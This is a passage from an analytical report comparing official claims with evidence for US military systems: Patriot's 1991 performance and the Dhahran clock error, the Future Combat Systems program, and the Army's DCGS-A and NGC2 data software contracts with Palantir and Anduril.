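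The explosion could have happened at any time since the previous frame, so the Scud might have traveled up to one unit after it. If the Scud and the cloud are N units apart in the picture, the Scud was therefore at least N minus 1 units from the explosion when it happened. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if N was 3 or more. The Scud was then at least two units away, or about 140 meters at 2 km per second, far more than the 5 to 10 meters within which the pellets were effective. The calculation assumes that the two missiles met nearly head-on.

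Analysts had footage of up to 32 interception attempts against 17 Scuds, and scored 24 attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, a cloud hid the Scud and they could not measure its distance from the Patriot, so they looked at what happened next. Postol (1992) described one such case to Congress, in which the warhead emerged from the cloud a tenth of a second later and exploded on the ground after about 11 seconds. He thought the Patriot had homed in on a piece of fuel tank.

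Postol and Lewis judged the outcomes for another 12 Scuds mainly from flashes or damage on the ground. In all, they counted 28 failures, one Scud that may have landed outside the defended area, and no warhead kills.

According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts it consulted rejected the method. They said that the cameras were too slow, that a single camera could not show depth and that broadcasters might have spliced the tapes. GAO did no technical review of the videos. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that even a successful Patriot would appear to explode behind its target, because the Scud would have moved on before the next frame. He was right, but Postol and Lewis had already allowed for one frame of movement. Zimmerman also tried to measure misses from the apparent size of the explosions, but withdrew that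 analysis in 1993.

Sullivan and colleagues found most of the objections weak. They also compared the totals without relying on clear misses. Nineteen engagements ended with extensive ground damage or a flash on impact, and all 19 were failures. The Army admitted only 18 failures among all 44 engagements, so its figure was too low even if Patriot succeeded in the other 25. However, the panel did not measure the tapes itself, and one member doubted that Postol and Lewis had correctly identified the warhead.

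Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon engineers, replied with Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). They accepted eight of the failures on the evidence of ground damage but disputed most of the rest. Their best argument was that an intact Scud might produce a flash on impact even if Patriot had disabled its warhead, because it hits the ground with more than twice the energy in its explosive. Sullivan and colleagues had answered that nearly every engaged Scud must have exploded, because the Army reported only three duds among them. Stein and colleagues said that the Army had counted only duds intact enough to confirm.

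The outcome depends heavily on these flashes, because 11 of the 19 failures have no ground damage to support them. If all 11 flashes came from disabled warheads, the Army's 18 failures would consist of the eight with ground damage and ten among the other 25 engagements. Patriot's success rate in those 25 would then be 60 percent, close to the Army's overall claim. If most of the flashes were real explosions, Patriot would have needed a much better record in those 25 than the Army claimed overall.

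Stein and colleagues also constructed a case in which a Patriot passes within 10 meters of a Scud but appears on video to miss by 3.8 units. This refutes the claim that the method could never mistake a success for a clear miss. But the example requires a slow Scud at low altitude, a Patriot crossing at 30 degrees and a camera looking almost straight up the Scud's path. Postol and Lewis reported that only one of the 32 attempts they examined was filmed from close to that angle, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain many of the 24 misses.

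### What remains unresolved

Nobody outside the government can compare the two sets of scores missile by missile, because the Army classified its own. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to combine the videos with the classified data, but the Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little. Postol and Lewis scored two engagements as clear misses, but Stein and colleagues say searchers found Scud debris from both with Patriot fragment holes or embedded Patriot parts. An independent examination of that debris might settle those cases. The cause of the flashes is still in dispute.

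The public evidence makes the Army's 59 percent figure hard to believe, but does not establish that Patriot destroyed nothing. The mark for function is "missed" because the system probably failed to stop most of the warheads it engaged. Someone who trusts the Army's final figure would choose "partly met". Quantity is "met" because of the emergency production. Date and cost have no marks because the claims concerned performance. Postol's work does not count as a forecast because he assessed the war after it ended.

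### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery assigned to protect the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

After Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the target will be next and processes only the echoes from a small window, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation of it.

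GAO's figures match a tenth of a second stored as 838,860 divided by 8,388,608 (2 to the 23rd power). The exact numerator would be 838,860.8, and cutting off the 0.8 made every tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so the error grew to 0.34 seconds. A Scud traveling at about 2,000 meters per second covers 687 meters in that time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
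|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The program office knew of the problem two weeks earlier. Israeli commanders had used the recorders that the Americans declined, and on February 11 the office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud after a shift of 50 percent. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, Army officials could have easily calculated a limit of 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time, since the designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before moving.

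Programmers corrected the error in a software version released on February 16. On February 21 the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not define "very long". The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Instructing crews to restart it every few hours would probably have prevented this failure.

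The Israeli operators were able to give the only timely warning in this case because they had recorded what the system did.

### Measuring a weapon's effect in combat

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about other weapons used in the war, including the F-117 bomber, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army claimed a perfect interception record for Patriot. According to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information disputed this by citing the Army's own report, which listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions, although some of the other missiles did not need to be intercepted.

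Patriot crews in 1991 had as much experience of fighting Scuds as anyone, but they could not tell from the explosions overhead or the kills on their screens whether a warhead had survived. Troops who use a weapon cannot reliably measure its effect on the enemy unless someone records the engagements and checks what happened to the targets. The same caution applies to combat claims for AI targeting software such as Project Maven and for American drones in Ukraine.

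## The Army's Future Combat Systems, 2003–2011

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest acquisition program the US Army had attempted. The Army intended to equip 15 brigades, each of several thousand soldiers, with new vehicles, robots, drones and sensors, all connected by one wireless network. Development began in May 2003. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the program in 2009, after it had cost about $14 billion and before any brigade had received the equipment. Work on a driving system for its robots continued until 2011. Unlike Patriot, FCS left no combat record, only forecasts, audits and early tests. Several organizations forecast the same costs and dates, so their forecasts are easy to compare.

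### Information in place of armor

The program was meant to solve an old problem described in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007): the Army's heavy forces could win a battle but took too long to reach it, while its light forces arrived quickly but lacked firepower. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said he wanted to be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours and five divisions within 30 days. According to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the cancellation, this goal led to a requirement that the new vehicles weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. The M1 Abrams tank, one of the systems FCS would replace according to Feickert's *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (2008), weighs more than 60 tons.

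The program's crewed vehicles would be too light to carry a tank's armor, so the Army proposed to compensate with information about the enemy. Sensors on drones, on robots and on the ground would find the enemy, and the network would show every crew the enemy's position so that the crew could shoot first. The full plan had 18 kinds of equipment, including eight crewed vehicles, four classes of drone and three kinds of ground robot.

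The Army believed it lacked the resources and flexibility to manage all this by its usual methods, so it hired a "lead systems integrator", a company that does much of the buyer's work. In March 2002 the Army and DARPA, which ran the early phase, chose a team of Boeing and the technology contractor SAIC. The two companies helped write the requirements, designed the overall system and selected the subcontractors, though the Army could veto their choices. Boeing itself supplied two of the main software subsystems. The vendor was therefore doing part of the job of the program office, which normally checks a vendor's claims.

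RAND considers the arrangement reasonable in principle, because the Army was short of engineers and many officials and outside organizations supported the idea. But the performance fees worked badly. The Army shared so many decisions with the contractors that the contractors could always trace a problem to something the government had done. This made it hard to pay them less than the full fee, so full payment was poor evidence that the work was going well.

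### Why everything depended on the network

Crews in the thinly armored vehicles would depend on the network to survive. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that software would control about 95 percent of the program's functions, and that more than three-quarters of the software under development was for the network.

The network was also unusually hard to build. A cell phone needs to reach only the nearest tower, and fixed equipment carries the signal from there. An FCS brigade on the move would have no towers, so each radio would also have to relay other radios' traffic. A message that passes through five radios takes up airtime at each one. As a brigade adds radios, relaying takes a growing share of the capacity, until at some size none is left for the users' own messages. The Army planned for more than 5,000 connection points on over 1,500 radio sets, with three million separate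 exchanges of information. GAO found that researchers had not yet solved the underlying problems, and it doubted that the Army could solve them on schedule.

The radios came from two other programs, which were also delayed. RAND reports that for several years the managers of those programs restricted their engineers from talking to colleagues on FCS because they worried that word of technical problems would get out.

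The schedule added a further risk because the Army planned to complete its detailed design review in 2011 but not to hold the first major test of the network until 2012. If that test went badly, the vehicles would need more armor, and the extra weight would affect the engine, suspension and tracks. The vehicles were already getting heavier. The Army had begun with a 19-ton vehicle, or about 24 tons with add-on armor, and found that it did not give enough protection. By early 2007 the designs weighed 27 to 29 tons. A C-130 could no longer carry them in practice, so the designers switched to the larger C-17. The Army still wanted a C-130 to be able to carry a vehicle stripped of its armor, but such a vehicle could not fight on arrival.

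### The competing forecasts

The table lists the cost and fielding forecasts and the counts of immature technologies that GAO published. Costs cover development and procurement and include expected inflation. "First capability" means a battalion, about a third of a brigade, with working equipment. Immature technologies are those below technology readiness level 6.

| Date | Source | Cost | First capability | Immature technologies |
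|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Army | $91 billion | December 2010 | |
| Late 2005 | Army | $164 billion | December 2014 | |
| March 2006 | Independent review team, reported by GAO | | | 31 of 49 |
| May 2006 | Pentagon's independent estimate | $203–234 billion | Several years after the Army's date | |
| March 2007 | Program office, reported by GAO | | | 11 of 46 |
| End of 2007 | Army, after cutting the plan from 18 systems to 14 | $161 billion | August 2015 | |

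The independent estimates came from the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which did this work before CAPE existed. In April 2003, a month before the program started, the group had also estimated development alone at $24.8 billion in 2003 dollars, compared with the Army's estimate of $18.1 billion. By the end of 2005 the Army had raised its figure to $26.4 billion. It had meanwhile restored four systems that it had left out in 2003 to save money, and had added early deliveries of some equipment to existing brigades. The program office attributed 46 percent of the increase to these changes. Without them the Army's new figure would have been about $22.6 billion, two-thirds of the way from its first estimate to the independent one.

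A simple base rate would have predicted the development cost as well as the independent estimators did. GAO found in a 2006 review of major weapons that development costs grew by an average of 4.8 percent in programs that started with mature technologies and 34.9 percent in those that did not. Adding 34.9 percent to the Army's $18.1 billion estimate gives $24.4 billion. Nobody could have used that average in 2003, but there had already been warnings about the program's risk. DARPA's director, Frank Fernandez, publicly called the program high-risk in 2000, when the plan still allowed about six years of preparation before full development. The Army then cut that to about three. Before development began, GAO advised the Pentagon to divide the program into smaller pieces, allow more time, or demonstrate more of the technology first.

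The larger estimate of $203 billion to $234 billion can never be checked, because nobody built the brigades. Neither the Army nor the Pentagon's acquisition board accepted it. In April 2007 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, estimated that development would cost about $38 billion in 2003 dollars, in the middle of the independent group's range of $32 billion to $44 billion. The Army disagreed with that estimate too. The agreement between the two outside groups is some evidence that the Army's estimate was too low, but it is weaker evidence because they may have used some of the same methods or data.

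FCS also avoided reporting a cost breach under the Nunn-McCurdy law in 2005. The cost of buying one brigade's equipment rose from about $4 billion to $6 billion in 2003 dollars, but the Pentagon had approved a new baseline.

The count of immature technologies fell by 20 in a year, but different assessors made the two counts. An independent team made the first and expected only four more technologies to reach level 6 during 2006. The program office made the second itself and moved several technologies from level 4 straight to level 6, including a fan for a small drone that had impressed Army leaders in a single demonstration. Some of this progress was real, and GAO gave the Army credit for it. However, the Army conceded that its active protection system, meant to shoot down incoming rockets, had reached only level 5, and that the lightweight armor it had been pursuing was inadequate. The light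 vehicles depended on both technologies, but a simple count gives each the same weight as the fan.

### Ninety-five million lines of code

The best-known number in the program's history is the estimated size of its software, which almost tripled in a little over four years.

| Millions of lines | May 2003 | January 2006 | August 2007 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 33.7 | 63.8 | 95.1 | 182% |
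| Effective lines | 12.8 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 53% |

The count of "effective" lines gives less weight to code that developers reuse or adapt than to code they write from scratch. The Army argued that this was the better measure and that the total had grown mainly because it now included commercial operating systems. *GAO says FCS threatened by software bloat* (Defense One, 2008) reports that an Army spokesman said using such software saved money. The figures for the later period largely support the Army's explanation of the growth, since the total rose by 31.3 million lines between January 2006 and August 2007 but the effective count rose by only 2.5 million. The comparison with the F-35 fighter, which had about a quarter as many lines, is fair only if both programs counted operating systems in the same way.

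The Army did not explain in its reply why the count of effective lines of code had grown by half since 2003. The estimates were also too low for software that developers had already written. The first of five planned installments had 6 percent more effective lines than expected, and the second was running 17 percent over when GAO reviewed it.

A line count is useful mainly for estimating effort, since more new code usually takes more time and money to write and test. If the estimate keeps growing, the developers probably did not understand the job when they first sized it. The count does not measure whether the software works, and a good programmer may do the same job in fewer lines. Leaving out a function can make the count look better when a project is in trouble, because it saves lines and time. In 2007, GAO noted that the first software deliveries were on schedule. A year later, it found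 that four of the five development teams it examined had redone work or postponed functions because their requirements arrived late. Defense One reports that developers dropped some functions altogether to keep to the schedule.

### The Autonomous Navigation System

The network would carry orders to the program's larger robots, and a package called the Autonomous Navigation System (ANS) would help them drive. SAIC gave General Dynamics Robotic Systems a $185 million contract to develop it, according to Photonics Media's *General Dynamics Robotic Systems to Develop Autonomous Navigation System*. Carnegie Mellon, which had worked on DARPA's earlier driving research, helped design it. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Navigation System* describes a single package that could control the MULE, a 2.5-ton robot with cargo, mine-clearing and armed versions; the larger Armed Robotic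 Vehicle; or the crewed vehicles.

ANS combined laser radar, imaging sensors, millimeter-wave radar and satellite and inertial navigation. Its software would detect obstacles, plan a path and follow a vehicle ahead. Descriptions of what it could do varied with the audience. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), written for Congress, promised a "semiautonomous capability". Three months later, according to Nextgov's *Army* (2010), a program official described a system that could react to its surroundings much as a human does.

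In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, the autonomous navigation system (ANS) reached its target of 55 km/h under remote control and followed another vehicle at various speeds and distances. It had undergone more than 2,000 tests by March 31, 2010, when it completed its critical design review. The Army announced that the review had found low risk, with 95 percent of requirements met; AFCEA (2010) puts the figure at 93 percent of 811 requirements. Defense Update's *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems (ANS) Matured* (2010) described the project as fully funded through 2013, and Defense Daily reported that formal qualification tests would start in 2012. The Army ended the project in the summer of 2011, saying that it "did not warrant continued investment".

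By then ANS had lost nearly all the vehicles it was designed to drive. The Army had sent the larger Armed Robotic Vehicle back to research in 2007. The crewed vehicles were canceled in 2009, and the cargo and mine-clearing versions of the MULE in January 2010, two months before the review. That left the armed MULE, whose design review was still more than six months away. The Army also planned to put ANS on a new robot for dealing with roadside bombs, but according to the GAO letter *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System*, that robot had yet to be developed. General Dynamics lobbied the Army to reconsider the internal analysis behind the cancellation, arguing that troops still needed protection from such bombs.

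The favorable review and the cancellation are compatible because a critical design review assesses only whether a design is ready for engineers to build and test prototypes. "Low risk" meant that the engineers could probably build what the specification described. It did not cover the risk that there would be no vehicle to put it on, or that the Army would no longer want it. Suppose the package had a 95 percent chance of working, its vehicle had a 50 percent chance of reaching production, and there was a 50 percent chance that the Army would still want the combination. If these chances were independent, the probability of fielding would be only about 24 percent.

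The percentage is also weak evidence of how well the system drove. According to AFCEA, the completed work included manufacturing components for test models, defining how soldiers might use the system, and blast and shock trials. These steps are necessary, but a robot that passes a shock trial can still get stuck in a ditch. The percentage also counts every requirement equally, so the few that remain may be the most important. No ordinary unit had tried the system in an operational test. GAO had warned in 2007 that if soldiers did not trust armed robots to aim accurately while moving, commanders might severely restrict their use.

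### The cancellation and what survived

Gates announced his decision in April 2009, and the Pentagon formally ended the program in June. He said that questions about the vehicles' design remained unanswered, that their light armor did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the plan had no role for the heavily armored trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. He also objected to the contract's fees.

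The Army kept a small package of equipment for its infantry brigades but dropped much of it because of tests in 2010. The guided missile hit its target in two of six shots, and the Army canceled it in May. Testers concluded that the ground sensors "provided the unit little useful tactical intelligence" and recommended stopping their development. Users also gave low marks to the kit that connected vehicles to the network.

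The exception, and the program's most successful product, was a 29-pound robot from iRobot. It needed very little of the networking and autonomy that the program was built around. A single soldier steered it with a video game controller to look for bombs and enemy fighters. Problems with the network kit prevented it from sending pictures to the rest of the unit, but it was still useful. Soldiers found that it slowed them down but said they would take it to war as it was, and the Army approved 48 for a brigade in Afghanistan.

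### Technology or changing wars

RAND traces the failure largely to decisions made before development began. The Army had used war games to explore a light, networked force, then treated the results as proof that it would work. The two capabilities that mattered most, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence about the enemy, had the weakest technical support. Planners wrote the requirements in a hurry and analyzed most of them only after the program had started. The schedule also called for developing the vehicles, the network and the underlying technologies at the same time.

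The program's defenders give more weight to outside events. The Army designed FCS in the late 1990s, chiefly for battles against other states' armies, and then had to fight insurgents who used roadside bombs. The program also had to compete with the wars for money. When the Army cut the program in January 2007, its acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the cuts were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. Two of the reasons Gates gave also concerned the wars. RAND partly agrees with the defenders. It judged the Army's intent "largely correct" and faulted the execution. RAND did the study for the Army and relied heavily on interviews with program veterans, who may have been inclined to defend the idea, but its findings are unflattering.

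Budget cuts can explain only a small part of the delay. Congress cut about $225 million to $330 million a year in fiscal 2006 through 2008, less than a tenth of the planned development budget. The first capability slipped nearly five years, and four of those came from a restructuring the Army announced in July 2004, before most of the cuts.

The argument about the wars is stronger, since it is unfair to blame engineers for failing to foresee an insurgency. Still, the Army had said its new force would dominate any kind of conflict. RAND concludes from Iraq and Afghanistan that no achievable level of tactical intelligence could substitute for armor. Gates ended the program three years before the first major test, so it is unknown whether the network could have protected light vehicles in a conventional war, though it might have done so with more time.

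The dispute affects the score, since an item that the buyer drops for other reasons does not count as a miss.

| Function | Quantity | Date | Cost | Who forecast trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed: none of 15 brigades | Missed | Missed | Fernandez on risk; GAO on technology and schedule; the Cost Analysis Improvement Group on cost |

A reader who fully accepts the defenders' case would give quantity no rating. The date would still be a miss, because by the end of 2007 the Army's own plan allowed about 60 percent more time to reach a first capability than the 2003 plan had. The cost rating is more debatable, because the Army's last estimate was about 45 percent above its first after inflation, which would have earned "partly met" if the Army had finished the program at that price. Cost counts as a miss here because the Army spent $14 billion without equipping a brigade.

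## Army data software: DCGS-A, Palantir and Anduril

While the Army was planning the network for Future Combat Systems (FCS), it was developing another for its intelligence analysts, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). DCGS-A outlived FCS but had similar problems. Palantir, a data analytics company that already sold software to intelligence agencies, said it had a better product and sued in 2016 for the chance to offer it. In 2025, the Army hired a team that included Palantir and was led by Anduril, a drone and software maker, to connect a whole division. The newer companies won both times, but there is much more public evidence of those wins than of how well their software works.

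### What DCGS-A promised

DCGS-A was meant to combine 16 separate programs into one network. Analysts would use it to collect reports, display them and "fuse" them, or identify which ones concern the same thing. Suppose a drone films a truck, an informer mentions a truck, and an intercepted call places its driver nearby. Fusion would join all three reports in one record. The Army wanted to do this for individuals, units, equipment, facilities, events and organizations. It also wanted each brigade to be able to use top-secret material, such as intercepted communications, together with ordinary secret reports. Defense One (2016) describes the result as a mixture of software the military had created and commercial products, including IBM's Analyst's Notebook and Esri's maps.

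### The laboratory and the field

The Army Test and Evaluation Command tested a new version of DCGS-A in a laboratory at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in August and September 2011. DOT&E reports that operators could carry out all their key missions, but had to fuse data on individuals and organizations by hand. Those two categories probably matter most against insurgents. The software averaged 3.8 hours between failures of an essential function, while the Army required 160. If failures occur at a constant rate, an analyst would have about a 4 percent chance of finishing a 12-hour shift without one, compared with 93 percent at the required reliability. DOT&E still judged the system mature enough to enter production before its full operational test.

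In May and June 2012 a brigade at Fort Stewart, Georgia, used the same version in the field, with much worse results. The fusion software was inside a secure area for top-secret material, but most of the data it needed was only secret and was kept outside. In the laboratory a single door had connected the two areas. At Fort Stewart, analysts had to get past concertina wire and guards, and data had to go through a security gateway. The officers who managed intelligence collection had their tools inside, while the operations staff they worked with were outside. DOT&E found that these barriers severely degraded the brigade's ability to produce a single picture of the enemy. Server restarts and other failures interrupted key tasks every eight hours on average, and users often had to redo lost work. DOT&E rated the system not effective, not suitable and not survivable against cyberattack, which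 the 2011 test had not covered.

DOT&E's first assessment was therefore too favorable, even though its staff had no stake in the program. They had relied on a test without wire or guards. The testers had also been so preoccupied with poor training in 2011 that they missed the problem with the secure area.

The commander of the Army's own testers wrote in August 2012 that DCGS-A was "effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable" in the field test, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). By then the Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on the system.

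The Army removed the top-secret component, fixed the most serious security faults and called the result Release 1. In November DOT&E found it at least as good as the systems that units already had, and the Pentagon approved full deployment in December. But Release 1 did not fully meet the original requirements, and because the Army had also removed the software for semi-automated fusion, analysts had to do more of that work themselves.

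### Why some units wanted Palantir

The Washington Times (2012) reported complaints from troops in Afghanistan that DCGS-A was too slow and unreliable to help them find the enemy. They had an earlier version than the one that failed the test at Fort Stewart, so the test does not directly confirm their complaints. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical tools.

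Some units asked specifically for Palantir's program, now called Gotham. Analysts trying to find the people who plant roadside bombs have to connect names, phone calls, places and past attacks. Gotham displays these connections and lets analysts follow them from one person or event to the next. Its users generally found it easier to learn than DCGS-A.

In April 2012 the Army Test and Evaluation Command circulated a favorable assessment of Palantir, based largely on the opinions of users in Afghanistan. The Army withdrew it and issued a revised version in May that no longer recommended installing more Palantir servers. Representative Duncan Hunter of California accused the Army of suppressing evidence, which the Army denied.

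Even the first version could not have shown which system was better. Analysts can tell when software is slow or crashes, unlike Patriot crews in 1991, who could not see whether they had destroyed a warhead. But analysts cannot easily tell what a program has failed to find, and the units that had asked for Palantir were probably inclined to like it. A test of both systems on the same data would have been more useful. The Pentagon's acquisition board discussed a comparison in December 2012, and DOT&E recommended one. Nearly a year later, DOT&E and the Army had still not agreed on its content, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*.

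### What the courts decided

For the next version, Increment 2, the Army wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the system. The deal was worth $206 million (Wilson, 2016, *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal*). Palantir, which sold a finished product, protested to GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, that these terms shut it out. GAO denied the protest in May 2016. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), GAO deferred to the Army's view that no commercial product met all the requirements and that one company should bear the risk of making the parts work together. The Army had given Boeing and SAIC a similar role in FCS.

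Palantir sued the Army in June. According to Nextgov's *Judge* (2016), the company claimed that Gotham did the same job as DCGS more reliably, more easily and for less money, while defenders of DCGS argued that Gotham lacked some of their system's functions. Both sides may have been right, since a product can be better at the tasks most analysts do and still lack functions that a few need. The Army formally determined that Increment 2 was not a commercial item one day after Palantir filed its suit, which was too late to help the Army's case.

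Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in October 2016. She found that the Army had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously" in violation of a 1994 law that directs agencies to consider existing products before paying for new ones, The Washington Times (2016) reported. An appeals court upheld her injunction in September 2018.

The judges were deciding whether the Army had followed procurement law. The appeals court found ample evidence that Palantir's products could meet the Army's needs, according to PubKGroup, but that evidence came from the case record, not from a test of the software. Federal News Network noted that the court ordered the Army only to consider commercial products seriously, not to buy from Palantir. The Army could have complied with the law and still rejected Gotham, if it had studied the product carefully and had good reasons.

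Instead, the Army began updating DCGS-A in smaller pieces, which it called capability drops. In 2018 it hired Palantir and Raytheon to adapt commercial products for the first of these, under contracts worth up to $876 million in total. In March 2019, after soldiers had tried both products, it chose Palantir. This choice is better evidence of performance than the court victory, because soldiers had used the software. But it shows only that the Army preferred Palantir's product to Raytheon's, not that Palantir's was better than anything the Army could have developed itself.

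### Anduril's eight-week prototype

By 2025 the Army was again trying to connect a whole fighting force, this time with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which would replace separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions with four shared layers. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that carry data, and the infrastructure layer provides computers and storage. The data layer makes information from many sources available in a common form, and the application layer contains the programs soldiers use to view it. On July 18, 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million agreement for Anduril's team to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division within 11 months (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025).

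Anduril soon announced that the division had used NGC2 in live-fire training "only eight weeks" after the award. Soldier Systems Daily reprinted the company's article as *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*. In the exercise, Ivy Sting 1 at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with new artillery software while other crews used the old system. Anduril wrote that crews using the old system struggled with delays, while those using the new software fired within seconds.

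The guns first fired on September 15, eight weeks and three days after the Army's announcement, so the date is accurate. However, Anduril had taken part in earlier experiments, and a battalion had tried an early version of NGC2 in March. The Army considered the prototype a continuation of that work with more vehicles and other additions, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). Eight weeks is therefore only the time from contract to demonstration, and software development began earlier.

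Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, told Breaking Defense (2025) that no single criterion would decide whether Ivy Sting 1 had succeeded. He added that the division had already met its success criteria because it had fired earlier than planned. This is a reasonable way to try out unfinished software, but success by these standards is weak evidence that the system is ready for war.

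### The "very high risk" memo

Ten days before the guns fired, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo on the security of the same prototype. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported on it in October. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) describes the memo's main findings.

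The NGC2 platform had no effective access control. A secure system normally limits what each user can open according to their role, so that a supply clerk can order fuel but cannot read reports from informers. On NGC2, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The platform also kept no log of users' activity, so if data were stolen, investigators might never learn who took it. It hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. The larger figures may overstate the risk, since automated scans often flag weaknesses that an attacker could not exploit.

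Together, the flaws might have let an enemy who broke into one badly written application, or took over one soldier's account, read the whole division's data without leaving a trace. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the memo also mentioned a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

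DCGS-A had failed at Fort Stewart for almost the opposite reason, since its barriers between secret and top-secret data kept analysts from doing their jobs. Military data software has to share information widely and still keep some of it from most users. Firing howitzers shows that the sharing works but not whether the software protects restricted data, so the demonstration does not contradict the memo.

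Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Even if true, this does not address the complaints about access and logging. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. He told Stone that vendors had fixed many of them within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

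Neither Anduril nor Garciga denied that the flaws had existed. Quick repairs are plausible because developers of early prototypes often leave security until later, and reviews are meant to find such flaws before more soldiers use the system. But the public evidence for the repairs comes from people responsible for the system. By August 2026, officials said that every application underwent code scans and a risk assessment, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed NGC2's defenses over the past year, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During one test, monitoring software had automatically isolated an application that was behaving strangely. These measures suggest a better process, but the officials gave no results that an outsider could check.

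### The exercises of 2025 and 2026

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives at Ivy Sting 3 in December 2025. The artillery software could not handle some of the firing missions, and one soldier called the event an "admin shoot", meaning that it satisfied a requirement without much resembling combat. Ellis said the missing code was not due until January. Another officer said that approving a strike, which could once take 20 minutes, now took seconds. The final defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 would withhold half of NGC2's funding until the Army gave Congress more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

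The closest thing to an independent test result from 2026 is the Army Test and Evaluation Command's evaluation of an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February. According to GAO, the command, which had also tested DCGS-A, found progress in all four layers, including data sharing with allies. It judged the communications resilient and effective, although the exercise had not stressed them to their full capacity. The command planned to examine later the system's vulnerabilities and how the data layer performs when communications are poor or cut off, which are among the things that matter most in a war against a capable enemy.

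The command is separate from the program office but belongs to the Army. GAO's summary also includes no failure rates to compare with the 3.8 hours measured for DCGS-A. DOT&E, which is outside the Army, has no chapter on NGC2 in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which is unsurprising because the fiscal year ended two weeks after the first live fire.

In May 2026 the whole division took part in Ivy Mass, an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks. On June 22, a month before the division's largest test, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the entire service, with Palantir as a partner.

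About 10,000 Army soldiers spent ten days in July fighting a trained opposing force in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on interviews with dozens of soldiers and others. Troops liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. But equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications lacked data that soldiers needed. Axios reports that some soldiers kept backup maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

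Army leaders called the exercise a success on the day it ended. More than 100 assessors had collected data, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026), but there had been little time to analyze it. The officer in charge of the simulations told Borgeson that his team was still working on more realistic models of disrupted networks. Ellis was more guarded than his superiors and described NGC2 as "functional but not optimized". His division had spent almost a year helping to develop the system, so he was not a neutral operator.

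### Winning a contract and proving performance

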